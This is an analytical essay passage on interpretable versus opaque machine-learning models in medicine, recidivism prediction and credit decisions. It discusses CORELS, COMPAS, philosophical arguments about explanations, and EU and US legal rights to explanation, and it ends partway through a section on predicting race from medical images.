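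The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can easily fix this by deleting the term or redrawing its curve by hand. Deleting a term doesn't push the predictions up or down overall, because the program shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this too reflects earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, even though it had readable models of its own. So a readable model lets people spot a dangerous pattern, but they can still overlook it.

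### A readable model with 4,456 terms

The hospital-return task had 3,956 inputs and almost 196,000 training patients. The additive model with pairs was as accurate as LogitBoost, but it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot carefully examine that many. Instead, they look at one patient at a time and sort the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. Usually fewer than a hundred terms matter for each patient. The model predicted a 93% chance of return for one patient, mainly because of earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the previous year.

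These explanations are completely faithful because they are parts of the calculation itself. They are also local. A person can follow the main reasons for one prediction and read any single term, but nobody can understand the whole model. Caruana and colleagues write that people can fully understand it at both levels, which seems overstated for a model with thousands of graphs. An error like the asthma rule would be particularly easy to miss, because terms that lower the risk come at the bottom of the sorted list, and a doctor who reads only the top six would not see them.

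### A rule list for re-arrest

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, together with their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will offend again. ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants, the company disagreed, and the data became a standard test for research on fairness. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it to ask whether a readable model could predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, found this list:

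1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Re-arrest here means a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm picked it out of an enormous number of alternatives. CORELS started with about 122 conditions, each with at most two parts, such as "18 to 20 and male". There are nearly 25 billion ways to arrange five of them in order. Older methods add whichever rule looks best at each step, and cannot tell how far the result is from the best possible list. CORELS gives each list a score,

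*R* = (share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

and looks for the lowest. The constant λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to remove errors on at least half a per cent of the cases to pay for itself.

The first rule that fits a case decides it, so rules added at the end of a list can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. The proof that a list is optimal depends on this. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, so its score is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. CORELS then tries two opening rules that by themselves decide 34% of all cases in the dataset wrongly. Any list that starts with these two rules will score at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so CORELS can discard all such lists at once, however they continue.

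Computer scientists call this method branch and bound. CORELS adds several shortcuts. For example, each rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the training cases, here 32 of 6,217 people. And if several unfinished lists contain the same rules in different orders, the program only has to extend the best order. When it has examined or excluded every list, the best one it has found must be optimal. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that it was optimal.

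"Optimal" here means having the lowest score on the training data, for the chosen λ, among lists made from those particular conditions. To measure how well the lists predict for new people, Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. The lists varied a little between rounds; most had an age range of 21 to 22 in the rule about 2 or 3 prior offences. On average they were right 66.5% of the time. COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, was right 66.0% of the time when a score of 5 or more was counted as predicting re-arrest. The difference is three or four people in each test group of about 690. A list that used only age and prior offences did about as well.

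Neither result is impressive. About 46% of the people in the records were re-arrested, so a model that always answers no would be right 54% of the time. Even that baseline is too low, because ProPublica made a mistake in preparing the data, as Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. It left out people it had observed for less than two years, but only if they had not been re-arrested. This left 998 too many re-arrested people in the data and raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. With the corrected rate, always answering no would be right 63.8% of the time. Barenstein found that the correction hardly changes the accuracy of COMPAS, so at this cut-off COMPAS is only a few percentage points more accurate than always answering no.

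So COMPAS and the rule list may have tied mainly because the records contain little to predict from. Angelino and colleagues themselves say that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise the wider practice of benchmarking algorithms on such records without considering the complexities of criminal justice.

### COMPAS is secret, but perhaps not complicated

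People often describe this result as three simple rules matching a black box. COMPAS is a black box because the company that sells it, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. It is not known to be a neural network. Burrell distinguished this kind of deliberate secrecy from the opacity of machine learning.

COMPAS seems fairly ordinary from what is public. Its documentation gives a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, such as history of violence, and the subscales come from a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, write that COMPAS is the product of years of sociological research, not a modern machine-learning method. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the company claimed in a later exchange that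 COMPAS is logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. If that is true, publishing the formula would be enough to make COMPAS readable.

According to the COMPAS documentation, risk falls with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting the raw scores against age and looking at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. These lowest scores would lie on a straight line if the documentation were right, but they fall by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. The company replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. So the only public explanation of COMPAS probably did not match the model, and because the model is secret, outsiders could detect this only by indirect reasoning that they still cannot confirm.

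Dressel and Farid had shown that age and prior convictions alone predict about as well as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant took this as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well, and added that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that critics often cite. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their simple scale on the same data they built it from. Angelino and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on records they had held back. The similar accuracy is compatible with COMPAS working as designed, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

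Angelino and colleagues also trained random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on the Broward County records. This comparison is less famous but more relevant to whether readable rules can replace an unreadable model, because these models really are hard to read. None was significantly more accurate than the rule list. But all of them received the same simplified inputs, 13 yes-or-no facts with age cut into a few bands. In the pneumonia study, cutting measurements into bands made the additive model less accurate, so the re-arrest test may have removed fine detail that a more complicated model could have used.

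### From equal output to equal use

Cynthia Rudin, who worked on CORELS, uses the redundancy argument against post-hoc explanations. A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, she argues, so any separate explanation that people still need must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. She concludes that people should train a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

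Rudin objects to opaque models, not to machine learning in general. CORELS learned its rule list from data, and she and her colleagues expect courts to keep retraining such models as new treatment programmes change who reoffends.

The claim that a faithful explanation would equal the model holds only if the explanation is complete. Rudin's later paper *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a 19-year-old applicant, "We refuse people who earn less than $5,000 and are 20 or younger." By the paper's definition, this explanation is completely faithful, because everyone it describes would be refused. But it doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses people over 20 with the same income, so it couldn't replace the model.

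Zhong and colleagues designed such explanations to make a model harder for competitors to copy, though they claim only to slow the copying down. A competitor can send in many made-up applications, collect the answers and the reasons, and train a substitute on them. This is in effect the redundancy argument as a business risk, because enough faithful explanations would eventually replace the model, even though a single one does not.

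The evidence from Florida is also weaker than Rudin's argument needs, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. COMPAS is wrong about 34% of the time and the rule list about 33.5%. If they were wrong about entirely different people, they would disagree about two-thirds of all defendants. They probably agree far more often than that, since both depend on age and their error rates are similar for Black and for white defendants. But the rule list is still a separate model that is about equally accurate, so it can't explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant an 8.

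Even if a short list did reproduce every COMPAS score, the two would still differ in use, mostly in the list's favour. A judge often knows something that isn't in the database, for example that the defendant has joined a drug treatment programme. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who can't see how many points the defendant received for age or criminal history has no scale for adjusting the score to reflect that knowledge. Mistakes in the data are also easier to find in a short list. According to Rudin and colleagues, the COMPAS score for violent crime uses up to 26 items. If clerks got 1% of items wrong, 23% of forms with 26 items would contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three items. Defendants could also check the three items themselves.

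Readable models also have disadvantages. COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10, while the list only gives a yes or no, so a court could not use it to distinguish medium from high risk. A company that publishes its formula can no longer sell it as a secret. A readable list can also be one that nobody would want to use. The list above predicts re-arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no prior offences. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using this CORELS list, but argue that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes.

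### Can a partly false explanation still help?

The philosophers Will Fleisher and Emily Sullivan argue that an approximate explanation of a learned model can give real understanding, even though it is false in places. Scientists often use deliberate simplifications, called idealisations, that are false but useful. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed container of gas builds up pressure when heated.

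This seems right as a reply to the claim that explanations must be exactly true, but whether a particular falsehood is harmless depends on the question. For example, ProPublica wanted to find out what drove COMPAS scores, so it fitted a simpler formula to them, with age, criminal history, sex and race among its inputs. The formula gave higher scores to Black defendants even after allowing for the other inputs, and ProPublica took this to be true of COMPAS. But ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. If the real effect is curved, as Rudin and colleagues believe, then part of what looks like an effect of race may be an effect of age that the formula could not represent. When they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. The straight line might have been a harmless idealisation for getting a rough idea of which defendants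 get high scores, but it was not harmless for finding out what drove the scores.

Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, because they can measure real gases at high pressure. Users of an approximate explanation often have no such check. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, suggest that explanations made after training could suit work like drug discovery, where an explanation only proposes a hypothesis for a laboratory to test. A false explanation there wastes an experiment, but in a bail hearing nobody tests the explanation this way.

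Rudin would probably add that scientists idealise gases because they cannot change how gases behave, whereas a court making a high-stakes decision can choose a different model. If a readable model predicts equally well, the court has no reason to accept a partly false account of an unreadable one. Understanding the model in general also does little to help the one defendant in ten whose explanation is wrong. Zhong and colleagues still take this position in 2025, and call approximate explanations unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. The argument is strong, but it depends on the factual assumption that an equally accurate readable model exists.

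### Many equally accurate models

Rudin's reason for expecting one to exist is an argument about what researchers call the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, *L*\* is the lowest error of any model under consideration, and ε is a small tolerance, the set is

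{ *f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }.

Because a dataset is finite, many models usually fit it almost equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and their predictions vary, it probably includes some that a simple function can approximate well. That function would also be nearly as accurate as the best model. As evidence that large sets are common, she notes that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, as they did in Broward County.

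She offers this as a conjecture and claims only that it is probably true. Even a very large set could contain only complicated models. The argument is most convincing when outcomes are noisy. In the Florida records, some people have identical inputs and different outcomes, so every model must get some of them wrong, and a complicated model has little room to outperform a simple one. Short rules can also exist without noise, as they did for Shapiro's chess positions, though finding them took ten weeks of a chess expert's help.

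One drawback of a large Rashomon set is that its models can disagree about the same person. The CORELS list printed above predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be re-arrested. The version that uses only age and prior offences predicts that he won't be, because it predicts re-arrest only for people with more than 3 priors and people under 25 with 2 or 3. Both lists are readable and about as accurate as COMPAS, and CORELS proved each of them optimal for the inputs it was given. Each comes with a faithful explanation of its prediction, but neither explanation gives the court a reason to use that list instead of the other. Rudin sees an advantage in this variety because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but their choice also determines which prediction this man receives.

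### Where readable models still lose

The cases so far all involve tabular data, in which each column stands for something people already understand, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin limits her strongest claims about accuracy to data of this kind. Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that modern algorithms can find short logical models about as accurate as opaque ones. They also report that additive models with step-shaped curves are currently the most common models for financial risk scoring, and that a program can efficiently convert such a model into if-then rules. Financial risk scoring therefore already uses readable models for much of what the redundancy argument would support using them for.

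The choice of readable model matters a great deal. On one of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, logistic regression trailed the neural network by 0.09 in AUC, a large gap. On the hospital-return data it trailed LogitBoost by 0.03, and only the additive model with thousands of terms closed the gap. Madsen and colleagues think most companies lack the expertise to build a custom readable model, so in practice they choose between a basic one, such as a decision tree, which is not competitive, and an off-the-shelf opaque model.

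Sometimes no model is clearly best, because models make different kinds of mistake. Angelino and colleagues also predicted which people stopped and searched by the New York police would turn out to have a weapon. Only about 5% did, so overall accuracy means little. Logistic regression, support vector machines and boosted trees found the largest share of the weapons, but they also wrongly flagged the most people. The CORELS list found fewer weapons but raised relatively few false alarms. Whether it could replace the others depends on how someone weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

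When the inputs are words or pixels, columns no longer have a ready meaning, and researchers have tried to build neural networks that are readable by design. Rudin reports that some image classifiers of this kind, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, are nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from. Madsen and colleagues are more sceptical, because such designs usually make only part of the network readable. They describe networks that break a question into named steps, such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". A person can read the sequence of steps, but each step is a small neural network, and there is little guarantee that the one labelled "filter" actually filters.

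## Loan decisions: knowing the acceptable reasons in advance

Rudin's case for readable models depends on the factual claim that an equally accurate readable model usually exists. The philosopher Scott Robbins reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without relying on that claim. In his view, an explanation should allow people to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a model's recommendation. When a model recommends refusing a loan, someone at the lender therefore needs to know which considerations led to the recommendation. Robbins argues that anyone who can use such an explanation does not need the model.

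### Robbins's catch-22

He names the problem after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which an airman can stop flying bombing missions only if he is insane, but asking to stop proves that he is sane. The argument runs:

1. Some decisions can harm people, and whoever makes them owes a justification. Refusing a loan is one.
2. If a learned model makes such a decision, it must come with an explanation that gives the considerations behind it.
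3. The explanation is useful only if a person can tell whether those considerations are acceptable.
4. A person who can tell this already knows which considerations are acceptable.
5. A programmer could write those considerations into an ordinary program, so nobody needs the learned model.

In his example, engineers spend millions on an explainable loan model that is as powerful as the opaque model it replaces. It refuses one applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It accepts another because he has a low ratio of debt to savings and a high ratio of income to rent. A loan officer should reject the first decision and can approve the second. But an officer who can do this already knows that the two ratios count and that height and skin colour do not, so the lender could have programmed the ratios in the first place.

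Robbins uses "explanation" to mean the reasons for a decision, not the mechanics. If his daughter hits her brother, he wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, not that she moved her right arm forward at high velocity. The explanation is also meant for the loan officer. An applicant may be interested to learn that her debts were high compared with her income, but she usually can't tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal.

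### Two lenders with the same list

Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because a list of acceptable considerations is not a rule for deciding. Suppose two lenders consider only Robbins's two ratios. Lender A makes small loans that people repay within a few months, so it cares most about income. Lender B lends for ten years, long enough for a borrower to lose a job and live on savings, so it cares more about debts and savings.

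Anna earns €4,800 a month, pays €1,000 in rent, owes €6,000 and has saved €2,000. Ben earns €2,500, pays €1,000 in rent, owes €1,000 and has also saved €2,000. With invented formulas, the lenders decide as follows:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income ÷ rent | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Debts ÷ savings | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Lender A: 2 × income ratio − debt ratio, accept at 5 or more | 9.6 − 3.0 = 6.6, accept | 5.0 − 0.5 = 4.5, refuse |
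| Lender B: income ratio − 2 × debt ratio, accept at 0 or more | 4.8 − 6.0 = −1.2, refuse | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, accept |

The lenders agree on all the acceptable considerations but disagree about both applicants. A programmer could use their list to choose which inputs to read, but would still need to know how much each one counts and where to set the cut-off.

Considerations can also interact. Suppose Lender B's records show that debt matters only half as much for borrowers who earn at least five times their rent, so B lowers the weight on the debt ratio from 2 to 1 for them. If Anna earned €5,000, her score would now be 5 − 3 = 2 and B would accept her. Under the old formula, the extra €200 a month would have raised her score only from −1.2 to −1.0. Nobody could have worked this out from the list of considerations. With ten considerations and three possible weights for each, there are 3¹⁰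 = 59,049 ways to set the weights and 45 pairs of considerations that might interact.

A lender can take its weights from a committee or from its records of past loans. The second method is machine learning, even when the result is a sum with two terms. So step 5 is wrong as it stands. Robbins (2025) comes close to granting this in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, where he writes that hiring committees can reasonably disagree about how much weight a consideration deserves.

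The example does only limited damage to his position, though, because both lenders' formulas are short and readable, wherever the weights came from, and lenders already use readable additive models widely. It shows that a lender may need to learn from data. A lender would need a model nobody can read only if the approved considerations interacted in so many ways that no readable formula could predict repayment as well, which a lender can check only by testing on its own loans.

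### Recognising a bad reason

Step 4 has a different weakness, because people can often judge whether a reason is good without being able to list all the good reasons. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) makes this reply to Robbins. People can tell whether someone identified a cat on the right basis or a driver braked for a good reason, but they are very bad at writing rules that define a cat or good driving. Buijsman points out that this difficulty is why researchers turned to machine learning.

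The reply is more convincing for cats than for loans, because bankers can name most of what matters to repayment, and Robbins himself names two ratios. A more helpful point for lending is that rejecting a reason takes less knowledge than approving one. Robbins counts a consideration as inappropriate if it is unethical, like race, or plainly irrelevant, like an applicant's star sign. A loan officer who could list only a few such considerations could reject the decision about the short applicant, but she could not program a loan rule from that list. Similarly, the pneumonia researchers had no complete list of good reasons to expect a patient to survive, but they could see that the asthma rule was dangerous.

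An officer who can only reject bad reasons will catch some bad decisions and miss others. She won't know how to judge a reason that is neither obviously good nor obviously bad, such as how long the applicant has had the same phone number. A reason that everyone considers good can also mislead her. Suppose a quirk in the training data leads a model to lower people's scores as their savings rise. If the explanation just names "savings", an officer who checks it against a list of good reasons will accept it. To catch the mistake, she needs to know whether savings raised or lowered the score, and preferably by how much. Even then, a programmer can't work out what weight to give savings just from knowing that they should count in an applicant's favour.

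Applicants can use an explanation without judging the lender's reasons. If Lender A tells Ben that his income is too low for his rent, he may notice that the lender has used his salary from two years ago. He can spot this error without knowing anything about prudent lending. Robbins accepts in a footnote that people may be owed explanations for purposes like this one, but sets the purpose aside because it does not give the lender's staff control of the model. Step 3 therefore holds for the loan officer but not for Ben. But a readable rule would serve Ben just as well, so his case supports explaining loan decisions, not using a learned model to make them.

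### What Robbins leaves to machine learning

Robbins concedes that a model may find considerations that nobody had thought of. His example is a diagnostic program that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor could not say whether this was a good reason, so the explanation could not justify the diagnosis. But researchers could test whether the eye colour is associated with the disease. If it is, doctors or an ordinary program could use it, and the learned model would still not have to make any diagnoses.

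In this approach, people use the learned model to find patterns, which they then check and write down as rules. This is harder to do for loans. Suppose a model finds that people who have kept the same phone number for ten years are more likely to repay. A lender can check its records to see whether the pattern is real, but that won't show whether it is fair to refuse someone for having changed her number, perhaps to get away from a violent partner. And if the model's accuracy comes from hundreds of small patterns like this, a lender could test and hard-code them all, but the program as a whole would be about as hard to understand as the model.

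Robbins advises deciding first which decisions need an explanation and not using learned models for those. He thinks the usual demand for explainable AI wrongly applies the requirement to the system instead of to its individual decisions. His daughter, for example, has to explain why she hit her brother, but nothing is wrong if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Similarly, he sees no need for explanations from a bank's fraud detector, because it only locks a card until the customer confirms the payment.

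Another of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the figures he cites, it recognises them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins says the program cannot cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it too. But he also reports a colleague's worry that operators might stop suspecting a cardiac arrest unless the program flags one. If they did, the program would cause harm, so its safety depends on how operators use it. Robbins admits it would be very difficult to show that a particular program carries no risk. His advice therefore gives clear answers for board games and loan refusals, but less clear ones for many cases in between.

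### Explanations at the level of reasons

Robbins asks for the considerations that actually produced a decision. The philosopher John Zerilli thinks people often need less than that. His *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* starts with how officials explain their decisions. If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn far more from being told that the council wants to protect local recreation areas, and believes the ban will do so, than from scans of its members' brains taken before the vote. This explanation cites a belief and a desire and doesn't mention neurons.

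Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, use knowledge of its design, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The third way is often the easiest, even when the thing is a machine. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the flow of electrons or from its code, but a decent player can narrow it down to a few moves by assuming that the program wants to win.

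In this approach, a network's "beliefs" are the facts fed into it and the generalisations it picked up in training, and its "goal" is to assign a score. Zerilli claims that this description is justified if it makes the outputs easier to predict, not that networks have beliefs as people do. An explanation of a loan model's decision might read: "People who owe more than twice their savings often fail to repay. Anna owes three times hers. So refuse." Zerilli holds that such an explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict the model's outputs much better than chance. Someone who knows the norms of prudent lending can then judge whether the decision was reasonable.

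Zerilli can therefore fully accept the mismatch argument. A network's internal steps may match no human concept, but in his view a justification does not have to describe them. The redundancy argument does not apply to his view either, because a rule that merely predicts the model's decisions much better than chance is not accurate enough to replace it.

Rudin's objection to approximate explanations still applies, because Anna cannot tell whether the rule is wrong in her case. Zerilli answers that the explanations should be no less accurate than those human officials give. He thinks it makes little sense to hold machines to a much stricter standard than the people they replace, whose brains are at least as hard to read. The comparison is reasonable but difficult to apply. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well officials' stated reasons match their real ones, in which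 case a lender could not show that its model had met the standard. An applicant can also question an official further and ask how he treated similar cases.

He recognises other limits. When many inputs contribute about equally, an explanation has to be long to predict well. And if a model relies on a correlation that nobody understands, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the decision was justified, even with a detailed explanation.

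By 2025 Robbins had come to think that explanations produced for a finished opaque model have no ethical value. In 2019 he had assumed, for the sake of argument, that such explanations were true. Now he compares them to translations from a language nobody can read, so nobody can judge how good they are. A lender will probably not give its model the applicant's race, but the model may pick up substitutes for race from addresses, names or combinations of details that no reviewer would think to check. Robbins advises against using black-box models wherever a decision has to be interpretable.

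People can test an explanation of a model, so the comparison with translation goes too far. If the explanation is that Anna's debts led to the refusal, the lender can enter her application again with smaller debts and see whether the answer changes. This test checks only one claim about one applicant. It would not reveal a substitute for race that was left out of the explanation, so Robbins's worry still holds on that point.

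### Judging a model by its purpose and results

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll would spend less effort on explaining single decisions. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because people built it for some purpose and decided that it was fit for that purpose. Reviewers can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how the designers know that the system does what they intended. Reviewers can also study the system from outside, comparing its inputs with its outputs and with what happens to people afterwards. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to run a learning program on data without thinking about what the result should capture, and he does not accept the complexity of the technology as an excuse.

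One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to rely on the quality of people's clothes. Well-dressed applicants tend to have higher incomes, so the correlation may be strong. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a model that relies on them is easy to manipulate. Kroll expects a proper review to reject it. Reviewers could do this without an explanation of any particular loan refusal. If clothing is a recorded input, they can find it in the design documents. If the model works from photographs, they can test it with pictures of the same person in different clothes.

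This partly avoids the catch-22. Kroll's reviewers have to know in advance what the model should achieve, for example that it should identify people who will repay and should not disadvantage a minority. They don't need a full list of acceptable considerations before they start, but they need enough judgement to object when they find that the model uses clothing.

However, a good result doesn't show that the reason behind it was good. Robbins imagines a chess player who finds the best move because he likes the board to look balanced. The move is good, but nobody should take his advice about the next one. A lender, unlike a chess player, also has incomplete results, because it learns whether the people it accepted repay but not whether the people it refused would have. Robbins asks how anyone would know that a loan refusal had been a mistake, and an audit of repayments can't directly show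 this.

Kroll recognizes that correcting a bias in a credit model is harder than spotting it. Suppose a model scores a minority group too low. A lender could raise everyone's score in that group, but if the model is also bad at predicting which members will repay, some of the new loans will go to people who can't afford them. Defaults would rise and the group could end up worse off, so Kroll wants lenders to study the consequences of a change as well as the scores. He doubts that giving individuals a right to an explanation would help, since an explanation of one refusal doesn't show how the model treats a group. But an audit of group averages would not give Anna the reason for her refusal, to which people in her position have a right under both European and American law.

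### A phone contract in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

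The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score showing that her credit standing was very good. Anyone can understand equal weighting, but this account did not explain why the operator had turned her down. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the city authorities replied that the agency had already told her enough, although it had given her no further information.

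A Vienna court then asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

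On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency cannot refuse to explain on the ground that the calculation is complicated.

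So the judges require an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The formula would have been faithful and "equal weighting" was intelligible, but neither met both requirements. If the mismatch argument is right about some credit model, a company using that model cannot give an explanation that does. The judgment does not discuss that possibility, but complexity is no excuse, so the natural conclusion is that a company should not make such decisions with a model it cannot explain.

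The requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Lender B could tell Anna that it would have accepted her if she had owed €4,800 instead of €6,000, which would have raised her score to exactly 0. The statement is short and true, and Anna can act on it or dispute the figure. It doesn't reveal B's weights or how B treats anyone else, so nobody could use it in place of the model. Partial explanations like this one avoid the dilemma that the mismatch and redundancy arguments create.

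But they leave the company a lot of choice about what to tell the applicant. Under its revised formula, Lender B could equally well have told Anna that it would have accepted her with an income of €5,000. If her address had also counted against her, Lender B could have truthfully told her about her debts without mentioning her address. The duty to make clear which data the company used should prevent the worst omissions, if someone checks that the company complies.

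The judges also dealt with secrecy, which Burrell separated from the opacity of learned models. A company that considers its formula a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment does not allow Austria's law to deny access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An official may therefore examine the formula while the customer gets an explanation in plain language. Robbins wanted explanations to put the lender's staff in control, whereas the Court of Justice wants them to help the person affected state her case and contest the decision.

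### Specific reasons in American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to know why a lender refused them credit. A refusal is one kind of "adverse action", and the letter explaining it is called an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the detailed rules, has said the notice must give the "specific and principal reasons". Vague or overly broad reasons do not comply, according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*.

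The agency applied this to learned models in two guidance documents. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that lenders may not use complex algorithms if that leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders not to rely on the checkbox reasons on its own sample form when those do not reflect the real ones.

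The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation under it, so lenders still had to give specific reasons. A year later the agency seems to have returned to its earlier position. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, and that the circular makes lenders with complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

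The agency has weakened the kind of review Kroll favours. A rule in force since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its effect on a group, even if nobody intended it. The other changes the law firm lists concern discouraging people from applying and special credit programmes, and do not affect the notices. Under this regulation, applicants therefore still receive individual reasons, but challenging a policy on its group results has become much harder. This is a problem if a model uses a substitute for race, because each notice may cite a respectable reason and only the group results would show the pattern.

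Even an honest lender may find it hard to say which reason was the principal one. If the score is a simple sum, the lender can report the term that lowered it most. Under Lender B's revised formula, Anna's debts subtract 6 points from her score and nothing else counts against her, so her debts look like the principal reason. But to get the loan, she would have needed either to reduce her debts by a fifth or to earn an extra €200 a month, just over 4% more. "Your debts are too high" and "your income is slightly too low" are therefore both accurate. This will happen more often the more the considerations in a model interact, even when the lender can read the whole formula.

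### The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions a company makes solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

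Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin for credit scoring on the same day, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have kept its original date and to apply already. A lender might still argue that the right in Article 86, which depends on a system being high-risk, has no effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

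## Medical images: predictions from patterns that doctors cannot name

A loan officer can judge a reason such as "her debts are three times her savings" because debts and savings already have names. A medical image classifier takes pixels as input and can use any pattern in them, including patterns no doctor has noticed. The best-known examples are networks that identify a patient's race from an X-ray or a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, neither of which specialists had thought possible. Both cases appear to directly support premise M2 of the mismatch argument, that successful models often use machine concepts with no human counterpart.

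### Race in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Their nine datasets included three large collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of 209,000 people, as well as CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks. The possible answers were Asian, Black and White for the chest X-rays, and only Black and White for the other images.

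The networks had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays of new patients from the collection they had learned from, and above 0.91 on X-rays from a different collection. AUCs reached 0.96 for CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The obvious suspicion is that the networks were picking up something familiar that differs between the groups, such as body weight. Gichoya and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each candidate predicts race without the image:

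| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
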